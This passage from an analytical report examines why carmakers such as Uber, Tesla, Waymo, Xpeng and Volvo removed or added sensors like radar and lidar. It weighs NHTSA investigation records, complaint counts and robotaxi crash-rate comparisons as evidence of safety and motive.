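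The same bias affects which layers an investigation examines. The NTSB describes the single lidar on the Volvo but does not compare it with the seven on the Fords, because the lidar had worked. Going from seven lidars to one may have been Uber's largest hardware cut, and it is known mainly because former employees talked to reporters. Hindsight can also make a cut look worse than it was. Once investigators know how a person died, leaving out any layer that might have saved her looks like an obvious mistake, while the false alarms that the same decision prevented go unrecorded.

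The NTSB's investigations are also weak evidence of motive. Federal regulations define them as fact-finding proceedings that do not assign fault, and the NTSB could recommend safer testing without settling why Uber wanted more cars on the road. It also relies on the companies involved for technical knowledge. The three-person group behind the NTSB annex on the car's automation consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a director from Volvo. This gave investigators access to data they could hardly have interpreted alone, but it also meant that the explanation for switching off Volvo's automatic braking came from the two companies that had agreed to do it.

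Journalists and congressional staff can ask about motive more freely than accident investigators, but their evidence is also selective. People who speak to reporters after a death had often objected to the decisions beforehand, and colleagues who thought the decisions were sound have less reason to come forward.

The Tempe investigation shows in detail how the loss of several safety layers can leave one distracted person as the only protection, and the MAX crashes show how much damage one bad sensor can do when nothing checks it. Neither case can show how often companies choose to go without such safeguards. Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls Uber's Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing* reports that the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, urged other developers at the Tempe hearing to adopt a formal safety system before they had a crash of their own. By then 62 companies had held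 permits to test automated cars with an operator in California, but only 16 developers nationwide had voluntarily reported to the federal government how they kept their testing safe.

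## Regulators' records on Tesla's removal of radar

Tesla removed sensors from cars it sold to the public, so its decision affected far more people than Uber's test programme and produced more records. Much of the evidence comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, which can demand internal documents from a carmaker and order a recall. NHTSA has investigated Teslas that braked when nothing was in the way and Teslas that crashed when sun, fog or dust blinded their cameras. Removing radar could make either problem more likely.

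Both investigations concern driver assistance. Tesla's basic package, Autopilot, keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The more expensive Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles turns and city streets, but a human must supervise it at all times.

### What Tesla removed

In early 2021 a new Tesla had eight cameras, one forward-facing radar and 12 ultrasonic bumper sensors, which use sound to measure the distance to nearby objects. Over the next two years Tesla moved to cameras alone.

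| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | New Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America come without radar |
| February 2022 | New Model S and Model X cars for North America come without radar |
| 2022 | A software update makes 2021–2022 Model S cars stop using the radar they have |
| October 2022 | Tesla begins leaving ultrasonic sensors out of the Model 3 and Model Y, with the Model S and Model X to follow in 2023 |
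| March 2023 | Tesla instructs technicians to disconnect the radar in 2021–2022 Model S cars |

The first Teslas without radar had more limited driver assistance than the cars they replaced. In the May 2021 announcement, quoted by Electrek, Tesla limited automatic steering to 75 mph and increased the following distance. It also warned that two features might be switched off at delivery: Smart Summon, which drives an empty car across a car park to its owner, and a system that steers a drifting car back into its lane. Tesla said it would start restoring these features within weeks. According to Electrek (2022), the 75 mph limit lasted until May 2022.

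Besides leaving radar out of new cars, Tesla told technicians to disable it in existing ones. Its service bulletin *Disable Front Radar Sensor* (2023) instructed them to unplug the radar, cap the connector and change the car's settings to show that it had no radar. The job took about 11 minutes. Tesla described the radar as "unnecessary" and the work as unrelated to safety.

Tesla therefore did remove a layer, which answers the first of the three questions. In some cases it removed the layer from cars that people already owned, and those cars could also have helped answer the second question, whether the removal raised risk. The same car, often with the same driver, used radar one week and only cameras the next, so comparing its performance before and after the update would have avoided many of the usual problems. Tesla has the data to make this comparison but has not published one.

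### The case for cameras alone

Tesla argues that adding a poor second sensor can make a car's perception less accurate. The radars in its cars measured distance and speed well but were bad at locating objects precisely, so they could confuse a bridge or an overhead sign with a stopped vehicle. If the radar indicated an obstacle and the cameras showed an empty lane, the software had to choose which reading to use. Once the cameras were right in nearly all such disagreements, using the radar would mostly add mistakes.

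Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made this argument in private messages to the editor of Electrek, who later published them. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* quotes Musk as writing that radar had come to reduce the signal-to-noise ratio, and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. The editor replied that some did, and Musk did not respond to that point.

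Musk's argument is reasonable. A second sensor can increase missed hazards, as in the earlier example of a car that brakes only when two sensors agree, but the fault there lies in the rule for combining the sensors. Software can give radar little weight under a bridge on a clear day and much more in fog. If it did this perfectly, radar could never make the car worse, because the software could ignore it whenever it was unhelpful. Real software is far from perfect, and improving how it combines sensors takes engineers' time. Tesla may have been right that its cars drove better without radar on most days, but most days are clear, so average performance is a poor measure of how the cars drive in fog.

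Tesla said that the Model 3 and Model Y had kept or improved their safety ratings in the United States and Europe without radar. TechSpot's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* reports that Tesla also claimed better automatic braking for pedestrians. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, and Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, withdrew their top endorsements of the Model 3 in May 2021 because they had not tested it without radar, then restored them that summer after doing so. InsideEVs' *Tesla Is Now Removing Ultrasonic Sensors In Move To Vision Only* also says that safety organisations soon approved the camera-only features.

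The retests are good evidence that a Tesla could brake for an obstacle in clear conditions without radar. They are much weaker evidence about braking in low sun, fog and dust, where radar should help most. Tesla was also improving its camera software at the time, which could have hidden any loss in performance from removing the radar.

The Washington Post reported in 2023 that some Tesla engineers were "aghast" at the plan to remove radar and asked a trusted former executive how to talk Musk out of it. They feared that raindrops or bright sunlight could block the cameras and cause crashes. Musk overruled them. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* quotes the Post's finding that crashes and near misses increased after the change. The Post based this finding on interviews with nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials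 and other experts.

The engineers' warning is more useful than the reported increase in crashes. The engineers identified the weakness that NHTSA later investigated, apparently before any camera-only car had reached a customer. No published figure supports the reported increase, and many of the people who described it had left the company. Tesla had fired one former test operator who spoke on the record.

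### The phantom-braking file

On 16 February 2022 NHTSA opened investigation PE22002 into phantom braking in 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. The opening document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), reports 354 complaints in nine months. The investigation ran for more than four years, and NHTSA set out its findings in the closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026).

A typical complaint described a car that slowed by 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the tarmac. The driver usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and NHTSA identified no collisions. The fault occurred only when Autopilot, FSD or Tesla's cruise control was engaged, and NHTSA treated it as separate from automatic emergency braking.

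Complaints to NHTSA rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by the day the investigation opened. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, partly to reduce the problem. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, citing the low demonstrated hazard. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect existed.

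NHTSA wrote one sentence about whether removing radar caused the braking. It said that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with the transition" from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This is a weaker claim than saying the transition caused the braking, and NHTSA published none of the data. But Tesla had driving records that outsiders lacked, so the match is stronger evidence than a similar pattern in public complaints would be.

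Complaints about phantom braking rose after Tesla removed radar, which suggests that radar had not been the main source of false alarms. Radar may have been filtering out the cameras' mistakes, since a shadow reflects light differently from the road around it but does not return a radar echo like that of a stopped car. Tesla may also have made the camera-only software more cautious to compensate for the missing sensor. In either case, radar would have helped prevent needless braking, at least until Tesla improved the software. The later fall in reports suggests that cameras alone could eventually detect obstacles without alarming as many drivers.

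### What complaint counts can show

CarAdvice's *Elon Musk overruled Tesla engineers on removing high-tech radars* reports 107 complaints of phantom braking in three months after Tesla went camera-only, compared with 34 in the 22 months before, a 23-fold increase in the monthly rate. Attributing all of that increase to the missing radar would be a mistake.

NHTSA dated the upward trend to November 2021, about six months after Tesla delivered the first cars without radar. If the 107 complaints are from that winter, as NHTSA's dates suggest, then Tesla was already selling these cars during about the last six of the 22 quieter months before them. Some delay would be expected because the number of cars without radar was still growing, but something else probably contributed to such a sudden jump in complaints.

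Publicity is the most obvious possible explanation for the rise in complaints. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that complaints began to increase days after Tesla recalled its FSD software over a glitch that could cause phantom braking. Hundreds more arrived in February 2022, after The Washington Post wrote about the problem. NHTSA also found that complaints coincided with the recall, news coverage and the opening of its own investigation. An owner may put up with a fault for months and report it only after reading that others have it too.

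Changes in publicity can make a stable problem look worse or look solved. NHTSA had 1,182 complaints by the time the investigation closed. If the annual figures for 2024 to 2026 count the same kind of complaint, about 800 must have arrived between the opening of the case and the end of 2023, most of them after Tesla's first updates. The updates may still have worked, since owners may have reported earlier incidents once they heard about the investigation. It is impossible to tell from the totals alone.

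Complaints also miss most incidents. Tesla held 25,731 reports of the problem, about 22 for every complaint NHTSA received. NHTSA's closing document lists 3,547 vehicles. If all the reports concern these vehicles, they averaged about seven reports each, and a few thousand owners who reported the problem repeatedly produced most of the record.

The number of complaints also has to be compared with the number of cars. NHTSA estimated that the investigation covered 416,000 cars when it opened the case and 695,000 when it closed it. It also revised the number of complaints at the opening from 354 to 314. These changes nearly halve the rate, from 0.85 complaints per 1,000 cars to 0.45, without any change in how the cars behaved. Neither rate accounts for how far people drove. If a car brakes without cause once in 10,000 miles, a commuter will experience it far more often than someone who drives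 only at weekends. A driver who stops using Autopilot because of the braking will have nothing further to report.

The most useful comparison would be between false braking events per mile with the system on in cars with and without radar, over the same months and on similar roads. Only some of the 2021 cars had radar, so Tesla could have made this comparison when the complaints began.

Complaints are even less suitable for measuring missed hazards. A driver notices every time a car brakes for a shadow, but if the software misses a lorry in fog and the driver brakes in time, the driver may never know. Complaint files will therefore make a sensor change that causes false alarms look worse than one that causes missed hazards, even though missed hazards are more likely to kill people.

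### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's second investigation began with crashes that Tesla had to report under a standing federal order. The document that opened it, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), describes four crashes in which FSD was on and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. In one, a Tesla hit and killed a pedestrian.

This preliminary evaluation, PE24031, lasted 17 months. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened that stage, covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and lists nine crashes and, as before, one death. NHTSA planned to examine six more incidents that might be related.

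The investigation focuses on a safety layer that Tesla added when it removed radar. From mid-2021, Tesla gave its cars a "degradation detection system", software to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. The system cannot detect objects through fog, but if the warning comes early enough, it can hand control to a driver who may have a better view or know to slow down.

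In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system warned that the cameras were impaired only immediately before impact, if at all. NHTSA learned of further crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers to the agency. In each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The missed vehicles are the strongest evidence in the file that radar might have helped. Radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does, and glare does not affect them. Even a basic radar tracks a moving vehicle directly ahead well. It is less clear that radar would have helped with the pedestrian who died, because a person returns a weaker echo than a car, or with stationary vehicles, because the software may confuse them with signs and bridges. NHTSA has not published a reconstruction that adds radar to any of the nine crashes.

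The number of crashes is small for 3.2 million cars, but NHTSA thought crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all of them consistently. Few people had used FSD on city streets with a working radar before Tesla switched to cameras, because it had been available only to a select group of testers since October 2020. Nobody can therefore show from public records that FSD crashes in fog became more common after Tesla stopped using radar.

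Tesla began work on an improved detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA closed the first stage, it wrote in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. Tesla had also announced in April 2025 that a new way of processing raw camera data, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminated the effect of glare. If so, improving the cameras would fix one of the three conditions in the file, but they still could not see through fog or dust.

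### The "Radar Saves Us" document

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter disclosed that Tesla had already given the agency an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considered particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. NHTSA demanded the emails, meeting notes, test records and technical reports behind the document, and an explanation of how it related to later design changes.

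The document's contents are not public. According to Electrek, it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects hazards that cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title. The document could also be a proposal by a few engineers that others rejected after testing, or a list of cases in which radar helped that omits cases in which it caused false braking. An analysis from early 2021 would show that Tesla had evidence against removing radar when it decided to do so, whereas one written after the crashes would show only what the company learned later.

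Other requests in the letter may be more useful for judging the decision to remove radar. NHTSA asked for any reduced-visibility tests Tesla ran before or after the 2021 switch, and for any comparisons between versions of the system. It wanted to know whether changes that reduced false braking had caused more missed hazards. It also asked for monthly mileage since July 2024, divided by driving mode. Those figures would make it possible to calculate complaints per mile, but they would not show how much of the driving took place in fog or low sun.

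In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also questioned this change and asked for the studies behind it. A driver looking away from the screen could miss a silent yellow message, so the change appears to make the driver a less reliable backup when the cameras have already failed. Tesla might have had a safety reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often.

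The quieter alert is harder to defend given Tesla's advertising. The letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including a claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and videos of drivers dancing or making espresso while the car drives. NHTSA asked whether each implied more capability than the system had. A driver who trusts the car in fog is more likely to be distracted when fog blinds the camera. Two layers of protection can then fail at once, as with Uber's lone operator.

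Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to answer. On 6 August NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The eight included the requests about "Radar Saves Us", testing around the 2021 switch and the trade-off with false braking. The answer to the request about the quieter alert was still due on 12 August. By early December 2026 NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation, and Tesla's answers were not public.

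Regulators' records on Tesla's removal of radar may stay secret. When Tesla answered NHTSA's first questions about low visibility, it asked the agency to keep the material it had marked confidential permanently out of public view. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that disclosure would help competitors improve their technology and might let hostile people smear the brand. A later response was entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Companies often make such requests, and NHTSA can still use the material. But competition gives Tesla a reason to withhold the evidence that outsiders would need to judge whether removing radar was safe.

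### A second network with the same eyes

A separate NHTSA file concerns Smart Summon, which moves a car with nobody in it. Snow had blocked the cameras of some cars, and Tesla responded by adding a second neural network, a program trained on examples to recognise what the cameras show. Tesla had also used a neural network to replace the readings of the ultrasonic sensors when it removed them. That network estimates from camera images which parts of the surrounding space are occupied.

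Adding a second network can make a car safer. If the first mistakes a grey post for part of a grey wall, the second, if trained differently, may recognise the post. The second network can also learn to identify a blocked camera and stop the car. But a blocked camera is a common-cause failure, because if snow on the camera hides the post, neither network can detect it, however well trained.

Suppose snow hides an obstacle once in 1,000 trips, and that each network misses one visible obstacle in 100, independently of the other. With one network, the car misses an obstacle about once in 91 trips. A second network reduces this to about once in 909. A third reduces it only to about once in 999, because nearly all the remaining misses are due to snow. Adding more networks cannot reduce the rate below one in 1,000 unless they recognise the blockage and stop the car.

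An ultrasonic sensor or a radar would not depend on the camera's lens, but snow can cover those too, so the old sensors might not have prevented every Smart Summon accident. Tesla's degradation detection system also relies on the cameras. It has to judge from their images whether they can be trusted, and in the crashes NHTSA examined it often failed to do so in time. Tesla has also used the camera-only approach in its robotaxis, which may have no driver present to compensate.

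### Why Tesla did it

The best-supported explanation is that Tesla removed radar out of conviction that it was useless or harmful. Musk gave the same technical reason in public and in private, and Tesla has kept FSD on cameras alone for five years despite crashes, investigations and criticism. Disconnecting working radars also makes sense if the company believed this. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported at the time that experts saw fundamental hurdles to driving with cameras alone. Musk's belief was therefore unusual, but there is little reason to doubt that he held it.

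Tesla has published no tests in poor visibility from before its decision, so it is unclear whether it had good evidence for removing radar. It sold the first camera-only cars with reduced features, which suggests that it removed the radar before the replacement software was ready. Given Musk's admission about high-resolution radar, his argument applies only to the radars Tesla had been using. According to InsideEVs, reports in 2023 indicated that some new Teslas carried a better radar, but NHTSA still described FSD in 2026 as relying exclusively on cameras.

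There is moderate evidence that Tesla wanted to save money. Autoblog (2023), summarising The Washington Post's investigation, says Musk believed he could remove radar to cut costs. Even a cheap part adds up over hundreds of thousands of cars, and Tesla also saved the work of combining radar with camera readings. But savings on parts can't explain why Tesla paid technicians to unplug radars in customers' cars, since it had already paid for those radars. Running the same software on every car might have justified that expense.

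The worldwide chip shortage of 2021 explains less of the removal, and at most may have affected its timing. Carmakers were struggling to get electronic parts when Tesla dropped radar, and Tesla began with the Model 3 and Model Y, which GearBrain reports it described as its higher-volume models. Starting there would have saved the most radars, but it would also have collected the most driving data, so the order of removal fits either explanation. Motor Authority reports that Tesla kept radar in cars for other markets until it judged the time right to change them, which suggests that it could still obtain some. A shortage also cannot explain why Tesla disabled radars it had already installed, or why FSD did not return to using radar after supplies recovered.

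The evidence that competition led Tesla to remove radar is indirect. Tesla was already selling FSD as a $10,000 option, and Musk was promising a car that could drive itself anywhere by the end of 2021. The Washington Post's sources described engineers rushing to release software before it was ready. A company under that pressure might well drop a troublesome sensor rather than spend another year learning to use it properly. But Musk set many of the deadlines himself, and the public record contains no message linking the removal of radar to a rival's product or launch date.

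IoT World Today's *Tesla Removes Ultrasonic Sensors From Autopilot* (2022) notes that other carmakers were increasingly relying on a wider range of sensors when Tesla dropped its ultrasonic ones. Tesla therefore cannot have been copying them, although it may have hoped to undercut them on price or reach full automation first. Competition probably made Tesla less willing to wait for better evidence, but little suggests that it would have kept the radar if its rivals had been slower.

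## Comparisons between carmakers that cut sensors and carmakers that added them

Waymo, Tesla's main rival in driverless taxis, kept cameras, radar and lidar while Tesla moved to cameras alone. Both now sell rides in Austin, Texas, so something besides competition must help explain the difference, such as money, engineering beliefs or how far behind each company thinks it is. The comparison shows that competition doesn't always remove safety layers, but competition may still be why Tesla removed its radar.

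### Waymo's smaller set of sensors

Waymo has been cutting sensors too. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reports that Waymo's sixth-generation vehicle has 42% fewer sensors than its fifth.

| Sensor | Fifth generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidar | 5 | 4 |
| Radar | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 23 |

Waymo (2024) said openly that it wanted a cheaper system and claimed to have kept its "safety-critical redundancies". It removed 17 sensors, 16 of them cameras, and still uses all three types of sensor.

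Removing duplicate sensors usually reduces protection less than removing a whole sensor type, because cameras share more failures with each other than with a radar. In fog, a car with 29 cameras has little advantage over a car with 13, but taking out the last radar would remove the only sensor that fog doesn't affect much.

Many of the old cameras pointed in different directions, so they were not really duplicates. Waymo (2026) says that its new 17-megapixel cameras can cover the area around the car with fewer units than 5- or 8-megapixel cameras would need. But when each camera covers more of the view, a cracked or muddy lens blocks more of it, and higher resolution doesn't help with that. Waymo relies on built-in cleaning systems, short-range lidars that overlap with the cameras, and lidar and radar to take over when a camera's view is limited. These measures are sensible, but neither announcement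 gives results from tests with a failed camera, so only Waymo's word supports the claim that nothing important was lost.

Waymo's crash record can't yet be used to determine whether cutting sensors affects safety. The company announced driverless operation of its sixth-generation system only in February 2026, after nearly 200 million driverless miles, so most of the record comes from older vehicles with 29 cameras.

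Waymo's motive was commercial, as Tesla's partly was. Waymo wants to build tens of thousands of vehicles a year, and at that scale 16 cameras per car are expensive. To cut costs, it bought fewer but better cameras. It also credits part of its savings to the spread of affordable lidar in consumer cars.

### Tesla's robotaxi service

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, three months after Waymo started there. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a small fleet that used only cameras, with a Tesla employee in the passenger seat and remote staff who could step in. On 22 January 2026 Tesla began removing the employees from the cars.

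Removing a safety monitor takes away a layer of protection, but a driverless taxi is supposed to work without a monitor, and Waymo removed its own years before Tesla did. Waymo's cars kept more protection because they still had radar and lidar to back up their cameras. In a Tesla robotaxi, the only backup for a camera is the other cameras and a remote operator, who generally relies on those same cameras to see.

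Tesla went further on 3 September 2026, when it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat car built without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA (2026) opened an audit of how Tesla had certified an estimated 1,000 Cybercabs as meeting federal safety standards. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks afterwards. NHTSA is examining how far Tesla relied on its own judgement that some standards did not apply to a car without manual controls. The audit does not concern the missing radar and lidar.

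Tesla could have asked NHTSA for permission before launching the Cybercab. Another rival, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, did so and received it in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. NHTSA was also rewriting its rules, and Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) treats Tesla's launch as a bet on the outcome. The agency replied that existing standards would stay in force until it had finished. Tesla seems to have launched anyway because it was in a hurry, though its lawyers may have believed that the car complied.

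Tesla also appears to have relaxed a limit on when its cars could drive. It used to stop its Austin service at 11 p.m. but now offers rides at all hours in every city it serves, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. A curfew is a crude safety layer for a car that depends on cameras, because it keeps the car off the road during some of the darkest hours. Better software might have made the curfew unnecessary.

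In October 2026 NHTSA also began considering a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. The petition lists no crashes, and NHTSA had not yet decided whether to investigate when it opened the file. Waymo has a comparable problem despite its extra sensors. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining nearly 2,900 Waymo robotaxis because they kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix. A car with three types of sensor can detect a stopped school bus and still illegally drive past it.

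Competition with Waymo is a plausible reason for Tesla's speed, but Elon Musk also has a personal one. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Musk's $1 trillion pay package includes a target of one million robotaxis in operation. That incentive would give him a reason to expand quickly even if Waymo did not exist.

### Why the crash rates are hard to compare

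The most quoted figures make Tesla look far worse than Waymo. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles of Tesla's Austin service. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of Tesla, counted 24 in nearly two million driverless miles up to September 2026. The best independent figures for Waymo come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurers' research body that retested the Model 3 without radar. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) found 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive reports the IIHS crash rate for human drivers in the same places.

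| Fleet | Human in the car? | Crashes per million miles | Crashes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, June 2025 to January 2026 | Yes, as a monitor | About 17 | All those reported to NHTSA |
| Tesla, January to September 2026 | No | About 12 | All those reported to NHTSA |
| Waymo, 2021 to 2024 | No | 1.28 | Those a person would probably report to the police |
| Human drivers, same cities and years as Waymo | Yes | 4.06 | Those reported to the police |

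The last column accounts for much of the gap. Robotaxi companies have to tell NHTSA about bumps that an ordinary driver would never report. The eight Cybercab crashes on file by mid-November included a collision with an SUV at 0.4 mph and a pothole strike at 5 mph, and four of the eight cars had a human supervisor. IIHS reviewed crash descriptions from the whole industry and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police.

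If the same 22% share holds for Tesla, about five of its 24 driverless crashes would count, or 2.6 per million miles. That is twice Waymo's rate and well below the rate for human drivers. But with so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 5.8 per million miles, a range that includes both Waymo's rate and the human rate. The 22% may also be too low for Tesla, because NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports in 2025, which removed some of the most trivial crashes from the data.

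The comparison also depends on the crash rate assumed for human drivers. Fortune found that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about four times as often as people using Tesla's own figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for human drivers, and eight times as often using a figure of one crash per 500,000 miles.

Rising crash counts can mislead too. Motorhead stresses that Tesla's driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the fleet was also growing fast. It had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*) and close to two million by the end of September. The dates don't line up exactly, but crashes per mile probably fell by about half, from roughly one per 50,000 miles up to July to one per 100,000 afterwards. Tesla's claim of "zero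 notable incidents" deserves similar caution, since it depends on what Tesla considers notable, and its cars had at least six reported crashes by the end of June.

Tesla's crash rate was also somewhat higher when a monitor sat in the car than after Tesla removed the monitors. This doesn't show that monitors are useless, because Tesla changed its software and service areas over that period, and a monitor may prevent serious crashes without preventing minor ones.

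Crashes involving remote operators also complicate the comparison. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one from July 2025, in which a Tesla monitor asked for help and a remote operator took over the car and drove it up a kerb into a metal fence. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes with a remote operator at the controls, three of them since the cars went driverless, and none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Lidar might have warned the operator about the fence, but these crashes are poor evidence about how well the car drives itself with cameras, because in most of them it had already stopped or could not continue, which is a separate weakness.

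Companies fill in the federal crash forms differently. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that Waymo enters "None" for the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered "Remote". A researcher who selects crashes marked "None" from 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Towing is a bad measure of severity because companies tow a robotaxi that can't restart its software even if the damage is slight. In just over half of driverless crashes, the car is empty, so there is no passenger to be hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between automated and human crashes.

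Mileage figures are the hardest to find. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies did not publish their driverless miles. Tesla said on 2 December 2026 that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari could not establish whether that included supervised driving. It probably did, since the driverless total was under two million at the end of September. Dividing the driverless crashes by 10 million would therefore make the service look about five times as safe as it was.

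The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers is much better. IIHS found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo reports similar results from many more miles. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, it reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for its human benchmark. Waymo chose the method and adjusted the human figure upwards for unreported crashes, but the agreement with IIHS is reassuring. The main exception is Austin, where IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers', in a small sample from before 2025. Waymo's later figures for Austin cover 21 million miles and show 84% fewer injury crashes.

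A difference between Waymo's and Tesla's crash totals does not show that lidar or radar is the reason, because Waymo also had a long head start, spreads to new areas in stages and operates its own cars on routes it has studied. Cruise also used lidar and radar, and never recovered from a serious accident in San Francisco. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Waymo executive Srikanth Thirumalai declined to say whether camera-only cars were safe for public roads, and said that the lack of comparable safety metrics ruled out a statistical comparison between Waymo's system and others. Waymo could isolate the sensors' effect by replaying its recorded drives without the radar or lidar data and counting what its software misses. That would not prove that Tesla's software misses the same things, but it would be more informative than comparing crash totals.

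### Carmakers that dropped lidar and carmakers that added it

Cars sold to the public offer a wider comparison, with companies moving in both directions at about the same time.

| Company | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Xpeng | Left lidar out of the P7+ in 2024, and later out of other models | Its software learns mainly from camera video |
| Volvo | Dropped lidar from the EX90 for the 2026 model year | Its supplier had not met its contract |
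| Rivian | Announced in December 2025 that it would add lidar to the R2 | Detailed 3D measurements and a backup for cameras |
| Xiaomi | Made lidar standard on the YU7 in 2025, after selling a base SU7 without it | Better driver assistance and safety |

Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker that had been among the first to sell a production car with lidar, dropped lidar from its P7+. It argued, much as Tesla had, that better software could compensate for the missing sensor, but it kept radar and ultrasonic sensors, while Tesla kept only cameras. The P7+ started at under 190,000 yuan (about $26,000) during a fierce price war. Price competition probably contributed to the decision, although Xpeng may have been right that better software made up for some of the loss.

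Volvo, by contrast, had made lidar a selling point. In 2022 it estimated that the EX90's sensors and software could reduce accidents causing death or serious injury by up to 20%. That forecast covered the whole system, and the lidar was not yet active when the first cars reached customers, so the figure does not measure what buyers lost when Volvo removed the lidar. Volvo blamed the removal on supply risk and on the failure of Luminar, the lidar's maker, to meet its obligations. Luminar filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, which makes the explanation credible. Lidar should therefore return once Volvo finds a dependable supplier, unless cost or a change of mind also contributed to the removal.

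Rivian, an American electric carmaker, chose to add sensors while competing directly with Tesla. It planned to sell the R2 without lidar at first and add the sensor from the end of 2026. Lower lidar prices made that easier. Hesai, a large Chinese lidar maker, said in late 2024 that its next main model would cost less than $200, about half as much as the previous one. Lidar units on the first self-driving test cars cost tens of thousands of dollars.

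Competition can also lead carmakers to add sensors. Rivalry among lidar makers lowered the price of lidar, and Chinese carmakers then used it to distinguish their cars from competitors'. Carmakers have a reason to fit lidar because buyers can see it on the roof and read about it in a brochure, while they can't inspect a car's software. This makes the presence of lidar weaker evidence of safety, since a company that fits it to impress buyers may make little use of its data.

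The benefit also varies with the price of the car. BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, announced in February 2025 that it would put driver assistance in almost its whole range, with lidar on the more expensive versions but not on the cheapest. A sensor that helps sell expensive cars can be the first feature a carmaker leaves out of cheap ones. BYD was adding driver assistance to models that had never had it, so it did not remove a safety layer from them. But people who bought the cheaper cars got less protection against a camera's mistakes, even though BYD clearly knew how to provide more.

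### Promises and rules that bind every rival

A carmaker may want to keep a safety layer but worry that rivals will save money by leaving it out. A promise by all of them to include it removes that worry if they believe one another. In March 2016, 20 carmakers that sold more than 99% of new cars in the United States made such a promise to NHTSA and IIHS, agreeing to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all their light vehicles by September 2022. IIHS expected the agreement to achieve this three years sooner than regulation could, and to prevent 28,000 crashes by 2025.

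IIHS announced in December 2023 that all 20 carmakers had met the pledge, some later than others. They faced no penalty for missing it, but NHTSA and IIHS published each year what share of each company's cars had automatic braking, so companies that lagged could expect bad press. IIHS had also begun to require good automatic braking for its safety awards, so some companies would have fitted it anyway. The pledge probably sped up adoption, but it is hard to say by how much.

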